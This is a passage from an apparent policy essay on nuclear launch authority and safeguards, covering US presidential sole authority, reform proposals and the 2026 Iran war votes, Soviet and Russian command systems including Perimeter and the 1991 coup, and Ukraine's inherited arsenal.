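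Crew reliability also depends on screening, which the Navy, like the Air Force, does through the Personnel Reliability Program. Abrams counted 1,024 certified people at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state around 1989. They were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons, 1,500 of them aboard Trident submarines. Relying on "special trust and confidence" at this one base therefore meant judging about a thousand people correctly, and continuing to do so as their marriages, debts and health changed.

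### What the clean record can tell us

No submarine of any country is known to have launched a nuclear missile without authority. This record is evidence that the risk is low, but it rules out less than people tend to assume. American missile submarines patrolled for about 36 years, from the early 1960s to 1997, without needing a code from outside to launch. If the chance of an unauthorised launch somewhere in the fleet had been 8 per cent a year, there would have been only a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record, so the true risk was probably lower. But a risk of 1 per cent a year, which no government would knowingly accept, would have produced the same clean record about 70 per cent of the time. Britain has kept a submarine on patrol continuously since 1969, and the same 1 per cent risk would probably have produced a clean record there too.

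The record also doesn't show whether crews or locks are safer, because locked weapons have a clean record too, as do the Minuteman missiles from the years when their crews could unlock them without outside help. Nearly all of the record comes from peacetime, and no missile submarine has been cut off from its headquarters in a nuclear war.

Better evidence would come from cases that stopped short of a launch, such as officers removed for good reason or crew members who objected to an improper step in a drill. Gower writes that the Ministry of Defence has kept records of every patrol since 1968, and that analysts outside the chain of command study each one. He reports how reliably messages reached the submarine, which is evidence that the crew would have received an order to fire. He gives no comparable figures on whether a crew would have fired without one.

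## The president's sole authority to order nuclear use

The two-person rule doesn't apply to the American president, who must prove their identity to order the use of nuclear weapons but needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Since 1997, American submarine captains have needed a code from ashore to fire a nuclear missile, and the code arrives with the president's order. The locks, paired keys and launch votes are therefore meant to stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the president's order, and they help to carry out that order once it is given.

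### Who advises, who passes the order on and who may refuse

If satellites and radars detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. They assess the attack, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight to absorb this and decide.

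The president could also use nuclear weapons first, with no attack on the way. The United States has never promised not to, and the laws of war are the only legal barrier. There would usually be time for discussion, but the president would not have to consult anyone.

The satchel kept near the president holds prepared plans for certain targets. The president can choose one or, if there is time, have Strategic Command draw up another. Many planners and lawyers work on a new plan, and any of them could object. Those who worked on the prepared plans finished long ago, without knowing when or why a president might choose one. So the more prepared options a president has, the fewer people need to be involved when the president orders a strike. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published Senate testimony by Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, who wrote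 that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. Colby gave deterrence as the reason, and a president's threats may indeed be less believable if the only options are very large. But more small options would also make a small first strike easier to order.

The Congressional Research Service cites former launch officer Bruce Blair's account of what would happen after the president gives the order. The Pentagon's war room would need about a minute to process the order, land-based missiles would launch in two minutes and submarines would fire in 15, and nobody could reverse the order.

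Few of the officials around the president have a formal part in ordering nuclear use. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in a memo to Congress in September 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". The defense secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer in the Pentagon's command centre could do that instead.

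Members of the armed forces may refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has said that they must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. Like any attack, a nuclear strike would have to meet the laws of war's tests of military necessity, proportionality, and distinction between soldiers and civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Kehler told a Senate committee in November 2017 that, faced with an order he thought illegal, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know exactly.

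In practice only a handful of people could use the right to refuse an unlawful order. A launch crew sees that the code matches but does not know why the president gave the order. The people in the conference would know more, but military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and lawyers have already approved the prepared plans. The president could also dismiss an officer who refused and give the order to the deputy.

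Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and was "not designed to debate the decision". One restriction is that a human must make the decision. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy prevents handing it to AI, and that Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the same principle in 2024.

### How the power came to one person

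The president's sole authority began as a restraint on generals. In July 1945 the air force received an order to drop the first atomic bombs on Japan and to drop more as soon as they were ready. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, told the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing.

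The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave custody of the weapons to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and only the president could order their transfer to the armed forces. When the military asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In September of that year the National Security Council's paper NSC-30 left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president. The officials who wrote these rules worried that military officers would make that decision themselves, and they seem to have given no thought to restraining a president.

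Eisenhower partly undid the arrangement. By the mid-1950s the military held many of the weapons, and a Soviet surprise attack might have killed the president before he could give an order. In 1956 he authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in air defence, and in 1957 he approved a broader permission for when an attack was under way and there was no time to reach him. Senior commanders received detailed instructions in 1959. Eisenhower was uneasy about putting any of this in writing, and the government kept it secret for decades.

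McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him in his second week in office that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the permission in force. So did Lyndon Johnson, who told a Seattle audience during the 1964 election campaign that control of the weapons rested solely with the president. In 1968 Johnson narrowed the instructions so that commanders would not answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The government has not said whether any such permission exists today. "Sole authority" has therefore meant that only the president can authorize nuclear use, either by ordering it directly or by letting someone else decide.

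In January 1962 Kennedy asked his staff whether he could launch an immediate nuclear strike without first consulting the defense secretary or the Joint Chiefs, what he should say to the war room, and how the person who answered would know it was him. A president can order such a strike without consulting them, and now uses the identification card to prove who he is.

Meanwhile, locks gradually removed other people's ability to use nuclear weapons on their own. The United States began fitting coded locks to its weapons in Europe in 1962, Minuteman crews lost their independent ability to launch in 1977, and submarine crews lost theirs in 1997. The president's monopoly had been only a rule, but the locks now come close to enforcing it physically, except against the officers in the command centres, who hold the codes. This makes an unauthorised launch much harder. It also makes a president who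 wants a nuclear strike the main person to worry about, because fewer other people could cause one.

### Major Hering's question

Major Harold Hering, the trainee launch officer who asked about the president's sanity in 1973, had by then served in the Air Force for about 20 years and flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. The Air Force maintained that launch officers did not need to know how the president's decision was checked. In January 1975 *The New York Times* reported that an Air Force board had recommended discharging Hering for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed, lost and left the service. He said he was not refusing to turn his key and only wanted to be sure that the order would be lawful.

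The Air Force had reason to worry that a launch officer who must first be satisfied about the president's state of mind might not launch in time, and deterrence depends on the crews launching. Hering could not have judged the president's state of mind anyway, because he would have had only a message and a code. That did not make his question improper. If the crew can't check, someone nearer the president has to, and the Air Force could not name anyone with the power to do so.

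Under the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president takes over at once. But they would have to agree before the president gave an order, because a launch takes minutes.

Thirty-six physicians and other doctors raised Hering's question again on 30 April 2026, when two senators entered their statement in the Congressional Record. *Medical Experts* (Christ, 2026) reports that they called for President Trump's lawful removal from office, citing what they described as mental instability combined with "sole, unchecked authority to launch nuclear weapons". The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. That leaves the cabinet, whose members the president chose, to answer the question.

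### Schlesinger's reported instructions

In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, in August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from the White House. Nixon was facing impeachment, and people close to him thought he was depressed and drinking heavily.

The evidence for the instruction is weaker than its frequent retelling suggests. Newspapers reported within weeks of the resignation that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched closely to make sure no unit acted on orders that bypassed the normal chain of command. Those reports concerned irregular orders to troops, and enforcing the chain of command was Schlesinger's job. The nuclear version rests mostly on later accounts, including his own recollections, and no written order has come to light.

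Even if Schlesinger gave the instruction, it might not have worked. A president's launch order goes to the duty officers in the Pentagon's command centre, who could have turned it into a launch message within minutes. Unless the instruction had reached every shift of those officers, one of them might have sent the message before anyone telephoned him. If it had reached them all, it would also have applied during a Soviet attack, when searching for Schlesinger or Kissinger could have used up the time available to respond. And Kissinger, as secretary of state, was not in the military chain of command.

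### Milley in January 2021

There is much better evidence for what General Milley did on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, phoned him and told her colleagues in a letter that day that the two of them had discussed how to prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. According to *Peril* (2021), by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley then called in the senior officers of the Pentagon's command centre, reviewed the launch procedure with them, told them he was part of it whatever anyone else said, and asked each to confirm that they understood.

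In his memo and in testimony to the Senate that September, Milley described the meeting as a reminder of existing procedure. He said he knew he was not in the chain of command and had not tried to put himself there. He also said he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. Some Republicans accused him of taking power that belonged to an elected president.

The two accounts agree on nearly everything except what the officers should have done if the president had called and Milley could not be found. If they would have gone ahead, Milley had only reminded them to call him, but if they would have waited, he had given himself a veto that no law provides. The first reading fits the rules better, because the president doesn't need the chairman's agreement. But the country's most senior general had just asked the officers, face to face, to confirm that they understood him. They would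 probably have been slow to act without him, and Milley must have known that.

### Safeguard or breach of civilian control

Defenders of such interventions can point out that if a president gave an irrational order tomorrow, only the few people who heard it first could stop it. Asking the president to explain the order, or insisting that the proper advisers join the call, might prevent a disaster while leaving the decision with the president. Officers also swear to support the Constitution and have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders.

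Subordinates who block a president's order have not been elected. Peter Feaver, the political scientist who described the always/never dilemma, has argued that in a democracy civilians have a right to be wrong, and that officers who block decisions they think foolish take over a choice that belongs to voters and their representatives. An officer who can prevent a reckless strike without authority can also prevent a justified one. By that standard, Schlesinger's reported instruction was less troubling than Milley's would have been if he had claimed a veto, because Schlesinger was a Senate-confirmed civilian in the legal chain of command between the president and the commanders, though he was still a subordinate overruling the president who had appointed him.

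It seems reasonable to accept delay and consultation and to reject a private veto. But an outsider can't tell which an official intends, and the official may not know until an order comes. Nixon and Trump gave no nuclear order, so neither episode shows that an informal check would have worked. Each check also depended on one man's opinion of the president. Like the two British submarine officers who privately agreed to wait for signs of an attack, Schlesinger and Milley could have reached a different conclusion, and few others would have known. A president can also appoint someone less likely to object.

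### Proposals to add a second person

Most current reform proposals deal only with first use and leave the president free to retaliate alone. In one such proposal, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University suggested that before the military carried out a first-use order, the defense secretary would certify that it came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. This would extend the two-person rule to the president. Both officials could act within minutes if someone could reach them, and neither could later claim to have been merely an adviser.

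Neither certificate covers whether the strike is wise, although an attorney general who thought an order insane would probably find a legal objection. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so a determined president could look for an acting replacement who would sign. The search would take time and alert many people, which is most of what the proposal could achieve against such a president.

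The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, H.R. 669 in the House and S. 192 in the Senate, would bar the government from spending money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president could still retaliate after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally. Democrats have introduced versions of the bill since 2016. The Congressional Research Service also lists a narrower bill, H.R. 8902, which would require the defense secretary to notify Congress, but not to get its approval, before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress had not declared war.

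The usual objection, that such a rule would be too slow, has little force when the rule exempts retaliation. Speed matters most when intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch. A strike to prevent the launch would count as first use, and a debate in Congress would take too long and reveal the plan to the enemy. Certification would handle this case much better than a declaration of war. The bill also lets the president decide whether an attack has begun. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and if a president believed one, they could launch without asking anybody.

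The second objection concerns allies. Dumbacher writes that countries under American nuclear protection want the United States to remain willing to use nuclear weapons against an enemy that inflicts extreme damage on them, even without a nuclear attack. If they stopped believing in that promise, some might build nuclear weapons of their own. A first-use rule would leave the promise in place but make keeping it depend on Congress or the attorney general. Based on Lewis and Tertrais's finding on collective decisions, certification would probably weaken deterrence very little. The effect of requiring a declaration of war is harder to judge, since Congress has not declared one since 1942.

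The Congressional Research Service describes the authority to order nuclear use as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war and control over spending. Supporters of the bill treat a nuclear first strike as the start of a war, which is for Congress to decide, while opponents treat it as a choice of weapon, which is for the commander. Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the country is already fighting. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* pointed readers to a legal paper from the research service on whether Congress can limit the power, and called the question unresolved. Certification raises a different problem, because the president would need the approval of two people who work for him.

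For political reasons, the question has not yet reached the courts. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but few members of Congress have signed on to the bills, which she thinks are unlikely to advance.

A statute forbidding first use without Congress could matter even if the president rejected it. Kehler's rule is that officers obey legal orders from competent authority, and at present an officer who objects to a first strike has to argue from the general laws of war or from doubts about the president's judgement. Under such a statute, the officer could refuse on a definite ground without deciding whether the president was sane. How much this would help depends on whether officers would treat the statute as binding if the president called it unconstitutional.

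### The Iran war and the votes of June 2026

Trump joined Israel in starting a war with Iran on 28 February 2026, without authorisation from Congress. On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran gave in. The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) said the words could refer to massive conventional bombing or be a veiled nuclear threat, and condemned them either way. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2026) asked Congress to intervene and said Vice President Vance had hinted that nuclear use was possible. In May, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) appealed to senior officials as well as to Congress, which meant asking for an informal check of the kind Schlesinger and Milley are said to have provided.

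On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to remove American forces from the war in Iran. *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (Murray, 2026) called it the first time both chambers had voted to end the conflict. The House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026), a guide from a group of former national security officials. The war went on, and American troops were still being killed and wounded months later.

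Trump could continue the war because Congress had used a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but never send to the president to sign or veto. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 allows Congress to end unauthorised hostilities this way, but ten years later, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot make binding law without giving the president the chance to sign or veto it. The Steady State's guide therefore treats the June resolution as having no legal force. Campaigners disagree. Demand Progress (2026) published a letter that called the resolution Congress's first successful use of the 1973 provision and accused the administration of escalating the war instead of complying. The National Iranian American Council (NIAC, 2026) urged Congress to enforce the vote by refusing to fund the war.

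A binding law would have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. With the same number of members voting, an override would have taken 282 votes in the House, where the resolution received 215, and 66 in the Senate, where it received 50. The first-use bill would also need two-thirds of each chamber under any president who opposed it. In September a further resolution failed to win a simple majority in the Senate, although ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reported that four Republicans voted for it.

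The armed forces went on fighting after the June vote. This suggests that when the president and Congress disagree about what the law requires, the military will follow the president until a court rules otherwise or Congress passes a clearer statute. A nuclear launch would be over long before a court could hear the case. The episode doesn't show how a general would respond to a nuclear order, though, which is far graver than an order to continue a conventional campaign.

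By autumn the argument had turned to whether Trump might use a nuclear weapon after the midterm elections on 3 November. He had dismissed the idea at the end of August as "a stupid question", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. On 16 October Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026) quoted him as saying "I wouldn't use nuclear". At a rally on 1 November, however, he said the United States would at some point have to give Iran "the hammer". The broadcaster Tucker Carlson claimed a nuclear strike might be days away. Cole (2026), in *Trump threatens to give Iran "the hammer" as Carlson alleges nuclear plot*, noted that Carlson offered no evidence and that fighting had by then stopped without a deal to end the war.

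Trump's denials were clearer than any of the alleged threats, and probably a better guide to what he intended. But a president can change his mind, and he could have ordered a strike without anyone else's consent. More than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, Common Dreams reported on 30 October in *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). They argued that using even one nuclear weapon would destroy a taboo that had held since Nagasaki.

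Three groups had organised the appeal, including International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Back from the Brink's *Sign-on letter on Trump’s threats to use nuclear weapons against Iran* (2026) went out two days earlier, when just over 70 organisations had signed. It said the statement would go to Congress, but the aim was to stir up enough public reaction to have "some impact on the President's decision-making".

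## Soviet and Russian central control

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, but a Soviet leader probably could not. The Soviet Union wanted to prevent commanders from using nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval, and it also divided the power to give a strike order among several people in Moscow. Some of those people tried to overthrow the Soviet president in August 1991.

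### Warheads in storage, missiles on duty

In the early years the Soviet armed forces did not normally hold nuclear weapons. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the nuclear industry kept the weapons as components in special depots, assembled them, and would have released them to the troops only when necessary. In Podvig's account, custody passed from the industry to the military in 1958, when a new body in the Ministry of Defence, the 12th Main Directorate, took over the warheads, which it still keeps. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, had supervised the bomb programme until 1953, and Western writers have often assumed that the KGB, the later security service, kept the warheads. The KGB's power over the system came instead from guarding the country's leaders and running their telephones.

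In those years, Soviet bombers did not stand alert with nuclear bombs aboard, and the early ballistic missiles were on duty without warheads. In 1960, when NATO was putting complete American bombs on allied aircraft, a Soviet rocket or bomber commander who wanted to start a nuclear war would first have had to get the 12th Main Directorate to bring him a warhead or bomb. The navy was the exception, because crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and early naval missiles when their ships deployed.

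The arrangement was slow. The directorate would have had to take the warheads out of storage, move them to a meeting point and fit them to the missiles. Soviet planners accepted the delay because they expected a crisis to give them time to prepare. They also expected to delegate launch authority if they had to, so even in this period strict central control applied mainly in peacetime.

Silo-based missiles ended the separation of warheads from missiles in the second half of the 1960s. Specialists fitted the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. The General Staff, the military's central command body, would have sent the launch order over ordinary military channels, with an authentication code for the crew to compare with one it already held. Coded blocking devices came much later than the first warheads, so for several years some Soviet crews, like Minuteman crews, may have had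 everything they needed to launch.

At about the same time, a government commission recommended that the country plan to ride out an attack and then retaliate, which required a much sturdier command system. Gennady Khromov told Podvig in a 2002 interview that the system's designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This was a target rather than a measured probability, and it could realistically have covered only equipment and procedures, not the loyalty of a defence minister.

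In peacetime the new system could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for transmitting the order. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet targeting expert, testified to the US Senate alongside Bruce Blair that by 1991 the long-range missiles also had coded locks, on submarines as well as on land. American submarines got theirs six years later. Soviet missiles on duty also carried explosive charges that could destroy them after a mistaken launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). The Kirkpatrick committee considered this precaution for American missiles, but the Pentagon apparently never adopted it. Blair called the Soviet safeguards much stricter than any other nuclear power's. Pavlov was less confident about the 15,000 smaller battlefield weapons, which had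 fewer locks and were easier to move.

### Three briefcases

The Soviet leader's nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, entered service in 1985. Unlike the American nuclear football, it is a portable terminal on a secure network called Kazbek. The defence minister also has one, and most sources agree that the chief of the General Staff does too.

If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre would set up a conference call between the three leaders. If they agreed, they would use their terminals to send the preliminary command. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to order a launch. The General Staff holds the launch codes and would send the order to the units. Lewis and Tertrais report that, until at least the early 1990s, the service commanders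 also had to send a separate code.

In the best-known Soviet false alarm, on 26 September 1983, warning satellites reported several American missiles, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If the system worked as Podvig describes, his superiors would probably have waited for an explosion before retaliating, even if he had reported the attack as real. He may therefore not have prevented a nuclear war, although he is usually credited with doing so.

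Accounts differ on how many of the three have to agree, perhaps partly because they describe different periods. Pavlov told the senators that all three had to authorise an attack, except in retaliation, and that the service chiefs had to approve it as well. In Blair's description of the Soviet procedure, the president and the defence minister each sent a code and the chief of the General Staff added a third. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that codes from two terminals are enough. Ven Bruusgaard (2022), in *Understanding Putin's Nuclear Decision-Making*, agrees on two, but says one would have to be the president's and the General Staff must also accept the order as valid. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet general secretary lacked sole authority, but knows of no reliable information about who had to be on the call.

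In none of these accounts can the president act alone. The important difference is whether the minister and the chief could act without the president. If any two terminals are enough, they could, and the safeguard against a reckless leader would also let two subordinates start a war. Ven Bruusgaard's version is more plausible for today's Russia, because its published doctrine reserves the decision for the president.

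Under Russian law, the prime minister takes over if the president dies or cannot serve, but the prime minister has no briefcase. Two officials with no constitutional role in the decision have one each. RealClearWorld's *Is Russia in Control of Her Nukes?* (2010) reported that the Russian analyst Alexei Arbatov had warned this could be dangerous in a crisis. A planned handover is easier. When President Boris Yeltsin had heart surgery in 1996, his prime minister controlled the briefcase until Yeltsin woke up.

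### Gorbachev's briefcase in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, several senior officials visited President Mikhail Gorbachev at Foros in Crimea, where he was on holiday, and asked him to declare a state of emergency. He refused. Prosecutors who investigated the coup later published testimony from the officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, so what happened to it is unusually well documented. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates the main passages.

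Nine officers had come to Crimea with the briefcase. Three at a time kept a 24-hour watch in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from Gorbachev's house. They took orders only from him, but the KGB guarded the estate and controlled its communications. The off-duty officers stayed at a military resort nearby, where they had no radio, television or telephone.

At 16:32 the watch lost every line except a radio telephone to the local government exchange, and was told only that there had been "a breakdown". A few minutes later General Valentin Varennikov, the head of the ground forces and one of the plotters, told the watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that the lines were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. Kirillov tried his direct line to Gorbachev, but it was dead too. A KGB general told him the matter was none of his business. Border troops had surrounded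 the estate and an air defence general had grounded the president's aircraft, according to Meduza's *Questions about the failed 1991 Soviet coup* (2021).

In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the division responsible for the briefcases, heard the next morning that a rock slide near Foros had broken the cable. By then he had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee was running the country, and he realized the rock slide was a pretext. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal back, but he could not telephone his officers until a deputy head of the KGB allowed it. The officers on watch left Foros by 14:00 on 19 August and flew to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane with the terminal, whose memory was now blank.

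The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters and had the second briefcase. Mikhail Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, had the third. Tsypkin counts Moiseev as a supporter of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991), which had also reported this, printed a correction the next day saying it had not been established. Operators in Moscow switched off both briefcases after Gorbachev's disappeared. The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. Some of the evidence for this comes from the memoirs of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who had an obvious interest in making the claim, but Blair also described the agreement to the Senate a month after the coup.

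| Who | What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev | Legal authority | Any means of communication |
| Vice President Gennady Yanaev | A claim to be acting president | A briefcase, or access to the Kazbek network |
| Yazov | A briefcase, until operators switched it off | The president's terminal and the service commanders' cooperation |
| Moiseev | A briefcase, until operators switched it off, and the General Staff's codes | The president's terminal and the service commanders' cooperation |
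| The service commanders | Command of the crews, and codes of their own | The General Staff's codes |
| The KGB | The telephone lines and Gorbachev's guards | Launch codes |

Under the Soviet succession rules, the military should have activated a spare briefcase for Yanaev. There is no sign that it did. Tsypkin thinks the officers in charge were in no hurry to give the symbol of state power to a man who was drunk throughout the coup and whose hands shook at his press conference. They would have had to answer to Gorbachev or Yeltsin if the coup failed.

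So no one person seems to have controlled the Soviet arsenal between the afternoon of 18 August and the collapse of the coup three days later, though somebody could still have used it. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system was disabled without the president's terminal, but Yuri Maslyukov, who supervised the defence industry, said the General Staff could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* quotes the prosecutor Valentin Stepankov's conclusion that control lay with "the supreme generals of the army and the KGB". Boldyrev may have meant only the normal route, since Pavlov also described a looser procedure for retaliation. If so, the main protection during those three days was that nobody in the General Staff falsely declared an attack.

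Blair told the senators he found it "unsettling" that the crucial obstacle had been the opposition of a few service chiefs. Their pact was an informal check like the ones Schlesinger and Milley are said to have set up, and it depended on three men believing that the coup would fail or should fail. On 2 September, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

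The locks did not stop the August 1991 coup plotters from cutting Gorbachev out of the nuclear chain of command, because they needed no code, only control of a telephone exchange and the gate to his dacha. The watch officers and their superiors went along, which Tsypkin attributes to decades of fear of the secret police.

### Perimeter

A system this centralised is vulnerable because an enemy might destroy the centre. The United States under Eisenhower addressed this risk by authorising senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a back-up system that could transmit orders to retaliate after Moscow had been destroyed.

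*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) was the first public description of Perimeter. The General Staff would activate the system in a crisis by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker outside Moscow. If the equipment there lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would put together a launch order complete with codes and send it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles. The Soviet Union tested the system on 13 November 1984, when a rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

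Perimeter is for use when the national leaders are dead, but evidence from the Soviet period indicates that it still needed people to launch. Somebody had to switch the system on, and Blair reported that a small team had to carry out certain steps in the bunker. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Valery Yarynich, who helped build it, said it was not totally automatic. Writers often describe Perimeter as a machine that would start a nuclear war by itself. RAND, for example, has called it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. RAND is right about the leadership, but the Soviet evidence contradicts the rest. Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, which they would have announced to the enemy as a deterrent. Podvig finds that the idea lacked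 support among the leadership and that the system never operated that way. Lewis and Tertrais reserve the name "Dead Hand" for that unbuilt version.

It is less clear how much the people in the bunker would decide. Blair described their job as mechanical, while Podvig writes that somebody would still have to assess the situation. Officers told to act under certain conditions might not think they had a choice once they saw that all of them held. There is also little information about the present system. The commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and Russia has since modernised it, according to an Interfax headline quoted in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* Ryabikhin repeats unconfirmed reports that it has artificial intelligence software at its core.

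Sources also disagree about who can switch on Perimeter. Blair says the General Staff does, while Lewis and Tertrais say either the Kremlin or the General Staff can. In Podvig's account, the reserve command post gets its power from the preliminary command, which the political leadership must authorise. If the General Staff can switch it on alone, Perimeter may be part of the route that Maslyukov said would have worked without a president in 1991.

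As a means of control, Perimeter has an advantage over American predelegation. Soviet leaders didn't have to trust generals and admirals around the world with advance permission to launch, and because retaliation was guaranteed, they could wait for proof of an attack. But the system depended on a single activation and one small team. In Blair's description, the missile crews also have no part in the launch, so no officer in the field could stop to check whether the war was real, as Forsyth said he would have done on his British submarine.

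### Ukraine's inherited missiles, 1991 to 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. The arsenal also included 44 long-range bombers with cruise missiles and 2,883 battlefield weapons.

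The successor states agreed on a joint command under Marshal Shaposhnikov. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were supposed to take part in any decision to use the weapons, and had a special telephone for this. In practice, Yeltsin and Shaposhnikov held launch authority. Kazakhstan's president told the French foreign minister in January 1992 that Yeltsin had secretly decreed that he could order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others.

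Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, worried less about being unable to fire the missiles than about being unable to stop Russia from launching them from Ukrainian territory, since Ukraine would suffer the retaliation. He wanted a "blocking button", which would have given Ukraine roughly the veto that the American officer had at a British Thor base. In April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian missile-guidance firm told him that nobody could add one without Russia's cooperation. By September he had settled for exchanging codes with General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the rocket army in Ukraine. The exchange apparently involved no hardware, so it would have worked only if Mikhtyuk had chosen to consult Kravchuk after receiving an order from Moscow.

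The usual summary, that Ukraine had the warheads and Moscow had the codes, is roughly right. NTI's *Ukraine* says the country never had operational control. However, an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute says that "preplanned launch codes" stayed in the rocket army's bunkers in Ukraine, while the authority to launch stayed in Moscow. Some of the necessary codes may therefore have been in Ukraine, with Moscow still holding the component that made them usable. No public source describes exactly how the codes were divided.

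Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons range from six to 18 months. Senior Russian officers told TIME it would take six months to a year, though they had an incentive to sound alarmed. Ukraine's engineers were unusually well placed because one firm in Kharkiv had built devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles, another had made guidance systems, and a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had produced the SS-24.

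Getting past the lock would not have been enough. The SS-24 could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, so it could not threaten the European part of Russia. The SS-19 could probably have reached Moscow, but its service life was due to end in 1998 and its fuel was toxic and corrosive. The cruise missiles were a more practical choice. There were about 500, with coded locks that Blair dismissed as "just gimmicks designed to buy time", and the Ukrainian air force reportedly had custody of them.

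If Ukraine had started work in December 1991, it would have gained control by mid-1993 even by the longest estimate. Kravchuk did not sign the agreement on giving up the missiles until January 1994, so the locks alone would not have kept Ukraine from gaining control before the negotiations ended. Moscow moved all the battlefield weapons, which had the weakest safeguards, to Russia by mid-1992 instead of relying on locks, despite a halt that Kravchuk ordered that spring.

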